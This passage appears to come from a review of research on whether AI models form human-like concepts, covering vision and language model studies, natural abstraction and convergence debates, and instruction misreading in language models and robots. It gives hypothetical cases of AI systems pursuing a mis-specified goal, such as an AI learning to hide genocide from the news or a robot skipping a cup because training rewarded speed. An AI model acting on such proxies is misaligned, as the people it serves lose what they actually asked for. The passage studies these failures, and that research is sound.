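Mahner and colleagues showed online participants the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and asked what the photographs had in common. Participants found no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% had a theme at least partly about meaning, such as animals or food. The photographs' scores support this difference independently of the participants' ratings. THINGS has many photographs of each kind of object, and scores on the most shared dimensions varied mostly between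 kinds, while scores on the least shared varied mostly among photographs of the same kind.

Models with more shared dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. Within each model, the more shared half of the dimensions predicted 42% of choices and the other half 37%, a reliable but not large difference. Guessing would predict 33% and the ceiling is 67%, so the more shared half covers about a quarter of the distance from guessing to the ceiling, and the other half about a tenth.

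Dimensions that people can't name and other models lack contribute as much, on average, to a model's similarities between photographs as the familiar ones do. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension and measured how much worse the rest reproduced those similarities. The loss was unrelated to the dimension's universality (the correlation was 0.01). Someone who inspects only the interpretable dimensions would therefore miss a lot of what determines the model's groupings.

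Some of those dimensions may seem mysterious partly because of the method used to find them. The method only adds up non-negative parts, and a network can store overlapping features that such a method can't separate. A different decomposition might find patterns that people recognise.

Differences in architecture, training data, size and ImageNet accuracy did not explain which models had more shared dimensions. Mahner and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the training objective, but the evidence for that is mixed. Among 23 networks that differed only in their training task, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had clearly more shared dimensions than those trained on tasks such as denoising. A comparison of SimCLR, CLIP and a combination of the two found no significant difference, but with only nine models it could easily have missed one. Fine-tuning towards human similarity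 judgments raised universality in eight of nine models. The method doesn't guarantee this result, because it measures universality by comparing models with each other, not with people.

### Self-supervised models and object grouping

To categorize an object in a picture, people must first work out which parts of the picture belong to it. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* by placing two dots on a photograph and asking 72 students whether both were on the same object. The students were right 90% of the time.

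For each model, the researchers trained a small network to answer the same question from the model's vectors for the two spots. They trained these networks on about 30,000 automatically generated examples and tested them on the students' 1,020 trials. The models in the table are all vision transformers of the same size.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 91.9 |
| DINOv2 | 89.0 |
| Masked autoencoder | 80.7 |
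| DINO | 76.5 |
| Supervised, larger version of ImageNet | 72.2 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 70.6 |

DINOv3's 20-point lead isn't all due to self-supervision, because DINOv3 also trained on far more images. In the fairest comparison, among models that didn't use a large dataset, the original DINO beat the supervised model by 6 points and the masked autoencoder beat it by 10.

DINOv3 also best predicted how long people took to answer. Two dots on the same object were harder for both DINOv3 and people to group when the dots were far apart. Adeli and colleagues then fine-tuned supervised models to copy DINOv3's pattern of similarities between image patches, and the models' grouping accuracy rose by about 8 to 18 points. This suggests that grouping depends largely on the similarities between patches.

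A model can group the parts of one object, such as a dog's ear and tail, without grouping similar kinds of objects, such as dogs and wolves. DINOv2 is nearly as accurate as people at the dot task, but before fine-tuning it scored only 57% on the coarse triplets in Levels.

### Coarse labels and human similarity

Since models do worst on broad distinctions, one could try teaching them only those. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, replaced ImageNet's 1,000 classes with as few as eight. To make the labels, they took the representations of a trained model such as CLIP, found the three directions along which the photographs vary most, and split the photographs at the median of each, which gives $2^3 = 8$ classes.

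They trained new networks from scratch on these labels and compared the networks' similarities with those in the human data. The eight-class network matched the human similarities better than an otherwise identical network trained on all 1,000 classes, and better than every pretrained model they tested, including CLIP and DINOv3. Agreement improved for 82% of the 1,854 concepts. Even networks trained with coarse labels on about 1% of the images matched the human similarities better than the 1,000-class network trained on all the images.

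Eight handmade classes, which combined natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, also beat the 1,000 classes, so the improvement didn't come only from what CLIP had learned from human captions. CLIP's knowledge may still have contributed something, because the handmade classes did slightly worse than the classes from CLIP. Splitting the photographs by raw pixel values didn't work, so the labels have to be meaningful as well as coarse.

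Mehta and Bonner correlate how people and the network rank all pairs of objects by similarity. If the 1,854 objects fell into ten equal groups, about 90% of the pairs would span two groups. A network could score well by separating animals from vehicles, even if it captured little about which animals are alike. The results for individual concepts have the same limitation, because they compare each concept with objects of every kind. As in Takahashi and colleagues' study, the correlation can be high even when individual objects match poorly. So the finding is good evidence that coarse labels teach human-like broad categories, but it doesn't show that networks trained on those labels have the most human-like concepts overall.

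### Typicality in language models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared the representations of more than 40 language models with people's judgments of how well items fit a category. They digitised these judgments from three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing.

The researchers first grouped each model's word vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors that enter the network and about 0.55 for each model's best internal layer. BERT-large, an older model trained to fill in hidden words, has only 340 million parameters but scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its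 size.

The match was much worse within categories. Shani and colleagues ranked the items in each category by how close their vectors were to the vector for the category name, then correlated that ranking with how typical people consider each item. If a model matched human judgments, its vector for "robin" would be closer to "bird" than its vector for "penguin" is. Most models had correlations below 0.2, and most of those trained on next-word prediction were below 0.15. The best-known exception was BERT, at 0.38. The layers that produced the best clusters had even weaker correlations with typicality.

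Shani and colleagues attribute this to language models compressing meaning more aggressively than people do. As evidence, they show that the models' clusters have a lower total when the information needed to specify items is added to the spread within each cluster. But k-means, the algorithm that formed the clusters, minimises that spread. Human categories didn't arise that way, so their higher total is unsurprising. The low typicality correlations are more informative than the compression result.

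Even those correlations depend on one way of reading the vectors, which is to compare two words directly. The word "bird" appears in many sentences where "robin" would be out of place, so its vector has to represent more than the idea of a typical bird. Other ways of reading the vectors give better results. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) finds directions in the vector space for attributes such as "soft" or "kind" and measures how far each word lies along them. These positions correlate highly with human ratings. The study didn't test typicality, but it shows that a model's vectors can contain human-like gradations that a direct comparison of two words would not reveal.

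### Embeddings or answers?

Researchers can also ask the model itself to rate typicality. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with human ones at 0.60 to 0.64, far above the figures from embeddings. However, Shani and colleagues couldn't include ChatGPT because its embeddings aren't public, so the difference may come from the model as well as the method.

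Models' answers don't always look human either. Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers and several open models to list kinds of everyday things, such as kinds of dog or pasta. Agreement between models and people was low, both on what they listed and on how typical they judged the items to be. About 18% of what the best model listed didn't occur in a large collection of Italian web text. The model had apparently extended real names by analogy, for example turning a five-armed candelabrum into a thirteen-armed one.

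*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison based on models' answers. The researchers gave 77 open-weight models a verbal version of the triplet task, asking which of two objects is more similar to a third. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 THINGS objects. The researchers used the answers to map each model's concepts, then measured how well each map fitted the human one.

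They give two reasons for using the model's answers. Nobody knows which part of a language model to compare with human concepts, and the right part may differ between models. Asking the model questions also gives it nearly the same test that people took.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a human-like map. Larger models also had more human-like maps, which was not true of the vision models of 2022. Training on images didn't help. A model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may give bad answers to questions it could have answered well, which makes its map less accurate. Part of the benefit of instruction tuning could therefore come from following the test's instructions better rather than from better concepts.

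General ability doesn't fully explain how human-like a model's map is. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, had a less human-like map than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. Even fastText, a simple method that gives each word one fixed vector, did well. Across models, the map was closer to the human one for objects typical of their category, and further from it for words with several meanings.

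*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compares how people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words on ten aspects of meaning. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's, though more so on some aspects than others. Model size accounted for only about 16% of the variation.

The right measure depends on how someone will use the model. Linear probes, image search and reward heads all work from the model's representations, so they call for tests of embeddings. For a chatbot, tests of its answers matter more. A developer who ranks birds by how close their vectors are to "bird" could find penguins near the top, even if the same model would answer "robin" when asked for a typical bird.

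## Whether learning converges on the categories people use

The differences between model and human concepts described so far belong to particular models, and better models might not have them. According to one argument, some categories fit the world better than others, so any system that learns to predict the world well will end up with roughly the categories people have. If this is right, the differences should shrink as models improve, and any capable model should have a concept that matches what people mean by "cow", or even "human welfare", in an instruction.

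### The natural abstraction argument

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction, in his sense, is a short summary of a system that keeps everything relevant to things far away from it. One of his examples in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) is a box of bouncing balls. Each collision magnifies any small uncertainty about where the balls are, so before long nobody can predict their positions. An observer can still rely on whatever the collisions leave unchanged, which is the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box. If $X$ is the detailed state of a system, $Y$ is something far away and $f(X)$ is the summary, then

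$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)).$$

In other words, once you know the summary, the remaining details don't help you predict $Y$. The argument from here to human goals has four steps:

1. The world abstracts well, meaning that for most physical systems the summary is much shorter than the full description.
2. Many kinds of learner find approximately the same summaries.
3. These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, including the ones in their goals.
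4. Someone who states a goal in human terms can therefore attach it to the model's own version of the concept.

Wentworth had made the case for the last two steps in *Alignment By Default* (2020), starting with trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain the trees, but no single variable in it would stand for "tree". Many neural networks have a neuron or a direction that responds to trees, even though they differ in architecture and training data. He argues that a network has far too little capacity to track molecules, so it has to use summaries. He expects "human" to be a natural abstraction as well, and thinks people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns.

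He put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values at about 70%. If they did, he gave a 10–20% chance that training on human feedback would attach a system's goal to that representation. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10% in the short term. Most of his doubt is therefore about attaching the goal. The feedback has to be good enough to favour the intended concept, but too noisy for the learner to work out how people produced it. Otherwise, the learner could score better by modelling the raters. He concedes that there may be no level of noise that satisfies both conditions.

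### Similarity needs a weighting

The ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969, challenges the claim that the world favours some categories. Under the theorem, if every possible way of grouping objects counts equally, any two objects are exactly as similar as any other two.

Four photographs show a cow in a meadow, a horse in a meadow, a cow on a beach and a boat at sea. Each photograph can be in or out of a group, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible groups. The meadow cow and the horse are together in four of them: the pair alone, the pair with the beach cow, the pair with the boat, and all four photographs. The two cows are also together in four groups, and so are the meadow cow and the boat. For any two of $n$ objects, each of the other $n-2$ can be in or out, so the two share $2^{n-2}$ groups.

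Some pairs of pictures can therefore be more similar than others only if some groups count for more than others. If "shows a cow" has a weight of 3, "shows a meadow" has a weight of 1 and every other group has a weight of 0, the meadow cow is more similar to the beach cow than to the horse in the meadow. If the two weights are swapped, the meadow cow is more similar to the horse.

A defender of natural abstractions can reply that prediction supplies the weights. Knowing that a photograph shows a cow helps to predict what else is true of it, whereas knowing that it belongs to the group "meadow cow or boat" hardly helps at all. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, work out one version of this. Their idealised learner has to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. They show that in its best representation,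 the dot product of two vectors equals the pointwise mutual information of the two observations, up to a constant:

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Suppose that cows appear in 1% of scenes and grass in 20%. If they were unrelated, both would appear in 0.2% of scenes. If both actually appear in 0.8%, the score is $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4$, or about 1.4. If cows and sand appear together a fifth as often as chance would predict, their score is about −1.6. There is some evidence from real data that such statistics can recover the similarities people perceive. Huh and colleagues computed how often colours occur near each other in small photographs, and the resulting layout of colours roughly matched the one people perceive. Language models trained only on text gave a similar layout.

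But the cow example also shows a problem with the reply. Cows and grass get a high score because they occur together, although people put them in different categories. The weights depend on what the learner predicts and what it predicts from. In the earlier example, changing the augmentations was enough to make the same model group the same handwritten digits by writing style instead of by digit. Wentworth's definition is meant to avoid this dependence by requiring that a natural abstraction not be very sensitive to what counts as "far away". So the theorem doesn't refute the claim that the world abstracts well, but it shows that the claim needs evidence from many different prediction tasks.

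### Do capable models converge?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the best-known claim that learning converges. Huh and colleagues named it after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. They propose that images and text are like shadows of one underlying reality, and that as models improve, their representations approach a shared statistical model of it. They expect this because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better able to find the best solution, and neural networks tend to learn simple solutions rather than complicated ones.

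Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a broad set of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. The more surprising result came from comparing vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each item, Huh and colleagues found its $k$ nearest neighbours in one model's representation (the set $A$) and in the other's (the set $B$). The score is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, averaged over all items:

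$$\text{overlap} = \text{average of } \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}.$$

Better language models overlapped more with vision models, even though the two kinds of model were trained on entirely different data. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours and 1,024 image–caption pairs, about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched on average, compared with 0.1 for unrelated representations. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

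"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" lists reasons why convergence might be limited. Its proof assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about the world, but a caption can't fully describe a solar eclipse, and a photograph can't express a belief in free speech. In the paper's tests, more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models. Systems built for one narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts. Researchers also often set out to build human-like models, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

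Other papers dispute the inference that models with shared structure are converging on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share semantic structure, but objects that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation and so can't be what representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the more practical point that agreement depends on the test data as well as the models. Two models could agree on images from Wikipedia but diverge on images that wouldn't appear in an encyclopedia.

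### What remains after calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of agreement rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. One cause is width, because measures that compare all the similarities at once have a chance level that grows roughly with $d/n$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $n$ is the number of test items. For shared neighbours, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours counted per item, so it doesn't depend on the model. The other cause is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances at a high score.

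To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. Only 5% of such shuffles should exceed the threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is then

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, for instance, becomes 0.14.

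They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centred kernel alignment, which compares the two complete tables of similarities, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

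You, Jang and colleagues (September 2026) replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. Counting shared neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, whereas centred kernel alignment is global and uses numerical similarities. They therefore added a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all $n$ items in a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of $n-1$ connections with the smallest total length, and then it counts the links that two models share. After the same calibration, this overlap also generally rose with capability, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score across the 204 pairs was 0.97.

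They then gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde{D}_X - \log \tilde{D}_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tilde{D}$ is a distance after rescaling and $\tau$ now sets how much disagreement to tolerate. A 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1, 0.39 when it is 0.1, and practically zero when it is 0.01. The table gives the average agreement that remained, as a percentage of the agreement without weights.

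| Tolerance $\tau$ | Shared neighbours | Shared tree links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| 0.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

A stricter rule necessarily lowers scores, so the drop alone is not very informative. It matters more that scores also rose much less with model capability. Better models agree more about which items are related, but their agreement about how far apart the items are improves much less.

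The minimum spanning tree is a somewhat less global measure than the word "global" suggests, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links are therefore nearest-neighbour links, which probably explains part of the close match between the two measures. The language models in both studies are several years old, so current models may agree more.

As models come to agree on which photographs are neighbours, classifiers that label a photograph by its nearest labelled neighbours should behave more alike across models. Classifiers that use a distance threshold are less likely to, because the models don't agree on distances. Both studies compare models with each other, and such agreement doesn't show that the models use human categories, since two models can share neighbours because both respond to grass in the photographs. Agreement with a language model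 is somewhat better evidence of human categories, because people wrote the text it learned from. The finding that the dimensions shared by many vision models are mostly ones people can name is also some evidence of human categories.

### Is "good" one of these categories?

Even if learners converge on "tree", the argument also needs them to converge on the concepts in people's goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, disputed this step in *Magical Categories* (2008). Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then giving them the goal of producing it. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful system trained this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that such a system would surely be able to tell smiley faces from happy people, since people do so easily.

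Yudkowsky answers that the training examples don't distinguish the category "smile" from "smile or molecular smiley face", because photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats fit both equally well. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ ways of dividing them into two classes. Each labelled image rules out only half of the divisions that remain. The learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some categories over others, determines which of the rest it learns.

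Like the ugly duckling theorem, this counting argument shows that a learner needs a bias, but not that it will have a bad one. *Are magical categories relatively simple* (2012) points out that simplicity depends on the concepts a learner already has. People find "smile" simple because "happy" and "person" are basic concepts to them. A model trained on a large amount of human writing has learned a lot about happiness and people, so the intended category may be fairly simple for it as well. Current language models can easily explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person, which suggests that their bias is better than one would expect from the counting argument alone.

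Yudkowsky's other point, which is harder to answer, is that the boundary of a category such as "smiling" depends on human values. People exclude the molecular smiley face because of what they want the machine to do, but someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. New cases can also force people to decide where a boundary lies. For example, labelled photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't settle whether it is murder to switch off a brain-damaged patient's life support, because nobody labelling them would have had to consider the question.

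It is also doubtful that prediction favours the right concept of "good". A model learning to predict what people write benefits from representing what each writer approves of, and writers disagree. The most useful summary for that task might be "what this person would call good", and pursuing that is different from pursuing what is good. Under Wentworth's equation, the only reason to prefer one concept over the other is how well each predicts.

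*The Pointers Problem* (2020), also by Wentworth, explains why attaching the goal is difficult even when the concepts exist. People care about things they infer rather than observe, such as whether a smiling stranger is actually happy. These are variables in a person's own model of the world, and some, such as the happiness of ghosts, correspond to nothing outside it. "Tree" is easier because it refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, which even an alien could notice. A system may predict badly if it adopts the person's model, but its own model may have no variable for what the person values.

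Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks which world they prefer. In some worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The person notices it, and ranks the world low, only if the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may learn from these rankings that people want to keep such killings out of the news. "No genocide" and "no visible genocide" both fit everything the person could judge, just as "cow" and "large animal on grass" both fit nearly all the cow photographs. The AI might well represent both concepts, but training on the rankings would still attach the goal to the wrong one.

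### Convergence that can break

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that learners often agree but gives a less ambitious explanation. It argues that learners arrive at the same abstractions when they face similar data and similar pressures, and may diverge when either changes. The essay compares this to the evolution of body shapes. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but have similar bodies because they all had to swim fast and save energy. The shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same seas without one, look very different.

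Some of the pressures are nearly universal. Any physical system has limited memory and computation, so it gains from compression. An apple's atoms have about $10^{25}$ degrees of freedom, but a few numbers for the apple's position and motion are enough for most purposes. According to the essay, aliens would therefore probably have arithmetic, geometry and physical objects, and perhaps containers and tools if they live at our scale. They would probably share "chair" or "promise" only if they study people.

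Its main evidence that agreement can be superficial comes from adversarial images. To make one, a program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a classifier's score for some wrong class, such as "toaster". It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises this score. Each change is too small for people to notice, but a typical image contains more than 100,000 pixel values, and together the changes can make the classifier label an apple as a toaster with high confidence.

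The network and a person may agree about nearly every apple in ordinary photographs, but the adversarial image shows that the network's category also includes images no person would accept. Tests on random photographs are unlikely to reveal this. If the two categories differ on one image in a million, a random test of 10,000 images has a 99% chance of finding no difference. A program that searches for differences can find one almost immediately. Optimization against a reward performs a similar search, as later measurements show.

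The essay then describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several copies of each image at different resolutions and required consistent answers across them. According to the essay, this made the classifiers much harder to fool, and the attacks that still worked made sense to people. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the cloud's white areas as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. So the classifiers could learn fairly human-like categories of mountains and elephants from the data, but only with a constraint that standard classifiers lack.

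This result fits the earlier finding that a network becomes far more shape-biased if its training photographs start out blurred and faint, as they would look to a baby. In both cases, changing how the network receives the same kind of data moved its categories closer to human ones. A defender of natural abstractions could still argue that ordinary classifiers are poor predictors, because they learn to label still images and don't have to model how apples grow, fall or taste. On this view, a learner that is fooled by adversarial images hasn't yet found the natural category, and such images should disappear as models of the world improve.

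Another objection, from a reader who favours natural abstractions, is that the essay doesn't explain how an abstraction that belongs to the world would differ from one that all similarly pressured learners use. Every capable learner has to predict well and use resources efficiently, so if those are the only pressures required, the two ideas nearly coincide. The disagreement matters only for categories that depend on more specific pressures. The same reader guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction. A second reader thought that it may be convergent among humans, whose moral instincts evolved for living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, but not among intelligent creatures that live like ants. A third replied that shared instincts don't by themselves explain shared concepts, because instincts determine what people want, while concepts determine how they sort the world.

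The essay raises this concern about models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, which some people believe has learned a general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural, it should hold up when a more powerful system acts on it, but if it is only convergent, it may match the human concept in nearly every case people have checked and still fail under strong optimization, as the concept of an apple does.

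### Telling natural from merely convergent

Both hypotheses predict agreement between models trained on web text and human photographs, so more examples of it won't settle the question. An informative test has to change the pressures while keeping the world the same.

Wentworth's proposed experiments provide half of the design. Researchers would run a detailed simulation and, without training any model, summarise one part of it by calculating which of its information is relevant to distant parts. This would show whether such summaries are short and whether people recognise them. Researchers would then train different learners on the simulation and check whether they use the same summaries. In 2021, Wentworth wrote that the tools for this didn't exist yet, since calculating the summaries directly was intractable for any reasonably complex system.

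The other half is to vary the learners' architecture, senses and objectives, but compare only those that predict the simulated world equally well. Otherwise any disagreement could be due to a weak learner. Researchers would then search for the inputs that each learner places most firmly in a given category. If the category is natural, these inputs should still fit the summary calculated from the simulation, whichever learner they came from. If it is merely convergent, they should depart from the summary in ways that depend on the learner's design. Fort and colleagues' result looks more like the second outcome, but it came from image classifiers, which predict labels and so don't meet the condition of predicting a world equally well.

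One reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggested a simpler test: training one learner on another's outputs and checking whether the two generalise to new inputs in the same way. This could show that two learners favour the same category, but not whether the world or their shared design is the reason.

Readers also debated whether clusters depend on how the data is described. Colours that form a tight cluster when described by their amounts of red, green and blue may not do so when described by hue, saturation and lightness. If no description is better than the others, a cluster may exist only relative to a learner's way of measuring. Another reader replied with an example in which points were drawn from two overlapping sources and then distorted by a smooth, reversible transformation. No visible clusters remained, but the shortest description of the data still involved two sources.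 Measures from information theory remove the dependence on coordinates, but researchers still have to choose how to divide the world into systems and which distant things to predict. A convincing test would have to vary those choices too.

A simulation could in principle provide a standard for apples and gases that doesn't depend on any learner. Nobody knows how to calculate "good" from a simulation. Researchers could still test whether a model's concept of goodness stays the same across architectures and under strong optimization, but they would have to judge the results by asking people, who may disagree or be fooled by the same cases that fool the model.

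## Instructions and examples read through a different category

Whether or not learners eventually come to share people's categories, people already give instructions to the models that exist. When a system doesn't do what someone asked, a difference in categories is only one possible reason. Suppose someone tells a household robot to put the cups in the dishwasher, and afterwards three objects are still on the table:

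- A Japanese teacup is there because the robot's learned category of cup depends on a handle. The robot sorts objects differently from the speaker.
- A plastic measuring cup is there, and people who hear the instruction disagree about whether it covers measuring cups. The instruction left the case open.
- A mug is there because it was hard to reach and the robot's training rewarded finishing quickly. The robot would correctly call it a cup, but it acted otherwise.

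The three cases also need different remedies: more examples of cups for the teacup, a clearer instruction for the measuring cup, and a change in what training rewards for the mug.

A tester can find out which reason applies by collecting the disputed cases and asking several people whether the instruction covers each one. The tester then asks the model the same question and compares its answers with the people's answers and with the model's behavior.

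| People's answers | Model's answer | Model's conduct | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with each other | Differs from people's | Fits its own answer | It sorts the case differently |
| Divided | Either | Either | The instruction left the case open |
| Agree with each other | Matches people's | Goes against its own answer | It acted otherwise |

The test has two weak points. A robot may try to pick up the mug and drop it, so testers have to record what it attempts separately from whether it succeeds. Also, a correct answer shows only that the model can apply the human category when asked. It may not have used that category while acting, just as a language model can name a robin as a typical bird even though its word vectors place a penguin closer to "bird".

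### Sentence form in place of subject matter

A language model can misread an instruction by responding to its grammar rather than its meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur in training data, in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025). "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If nearly every training sentence with this template is about geography, a model can learn to answer any sentence that has it with a country. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is meaningless but has the same template, and a trained model still answered "France".

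To test whether training can create such a link, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples. The examples covered 10,225 subjects and gave facts from Wikipedia, such as a place's country or an artist's genre. Each type of fact had its own template, with deliberately neutral wording. A place, for example, "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They then tested the models on five versions of each template, and also swapped in templates from other domains. The table shows the versions, using the Paris question as an example, and the range of accuracy across the three models.

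| Version | Example | Usual template | Template from another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.51 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91–0.93 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90–0.93 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Disfluent (random words, same parts of speech) | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13–0.24 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Paraphrase (same meaning, new template) | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53–0.84 | 0.44–0.63 |

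In the first three versions, a template from another domain lowered accuracy by about 0.4 to 0.5, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference as long as the template stayed the same. But the nonsense versions rarely produced the right answer, so sentence form usually wasn't enough by itself, and the Paris example isn't typical of these models.

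The neutral wording also complicates the result, because part of the drop may come from an ambiguous instruction and not from a wrong category. Someone who reads that Paris has an established relationship with a missing word can't tell whether the word should be "France", "Europe" or "fashion". In the training data, the template was the main clue to which fact the sentence was about, so it was fairly sensible for a model to use it.

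Tests of deployed models should give better evidence, because ordinary instructions name the task, but the results are mixed. Shaib and colleagues used three tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction data: judging the sentiment of tweets, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and writing summaries. On the tweets, accuracy with synonyms fell from 0.85 within domains to 0.48 across them for OLMo-2-7B, and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o, but stayed at 0.33 for Llama-4-Maverick. GPT-4o-mini fell from 1.00 to 0.44 with synonyms, but with nonsense wording it did better across domains (0.44) than within them (0.25).

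The way they sorted the templates probably exaggerates the drops. They couldn't see exactly which pairings each model had trained on, so they counted a template as familiar for an item if the model answered correctly when given the template's exact wording, and as foreign if it didn't. A template that fails in its exact wording will often fail with synonyms too, whatever the cause. Many of the scores are multiples of one eighth or one ninth, which suggests there were very few test items. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on this data.

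So fine-tuning can tie an answer to a sentence form. But I don't think these results show how common the problem is in deployed models, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. A more direct check would be to ask a model what each odd sentence is about and compare its answers with people's.

### Robots that follow the scene

The scene can override the instruction in robot policies. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three such models still completed their tasks in LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, after the instruction was deleted. The table gives success rates in per cent.

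| Model | With the instruction | Without it | Without it, where every task has the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 10.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 10.2 |

In most of the benchmark, a policy can infer much of the task from the picture. It can therefore score well without paying much attention to the instruction, so a high score isn't evidence that it follows instructions.

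Fang and colleagues then wrote 50 new tasks for the same scenes, all physically possible but with few or no demonstrations in those scenes in the models' training data. When told to do a new task, π0.5 completed it in 13.2% of trials and completed the scene's old task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the old one in 78.6%. π0.5's gripper touched the object in the instruction in 30.8% of trials and the one from the old task in 65.6%, so clumsiness doesn't explain the results.

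They describe the choice of an action $a$, given an observation $o$ and an instruction $l$, as

$$P(a \mid o, l) \propto P(a \mid o)\,P(l \mid a, o).$$

The first factor is how likely the action is given the scene alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits the action. Suppose the scene alone gives a 95% chance of moving the bowl and a 5% chance of moving the cup, and the instruction fits moving the cup ten times better. Multiplying the factors gives $0.95 \times 1 = 0.95$ for the bowl and $0.05 \times 10 = 0.50$ for the cup, so the robot still reaches for the bowl about two thirds of the time. If someone takes the bowl away, only the cup is left to move. In the experiment, removing the object from the old task doubled average success on one set of new instructions, from 20% to 40%.

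Their remedy runs the policy with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}).$$

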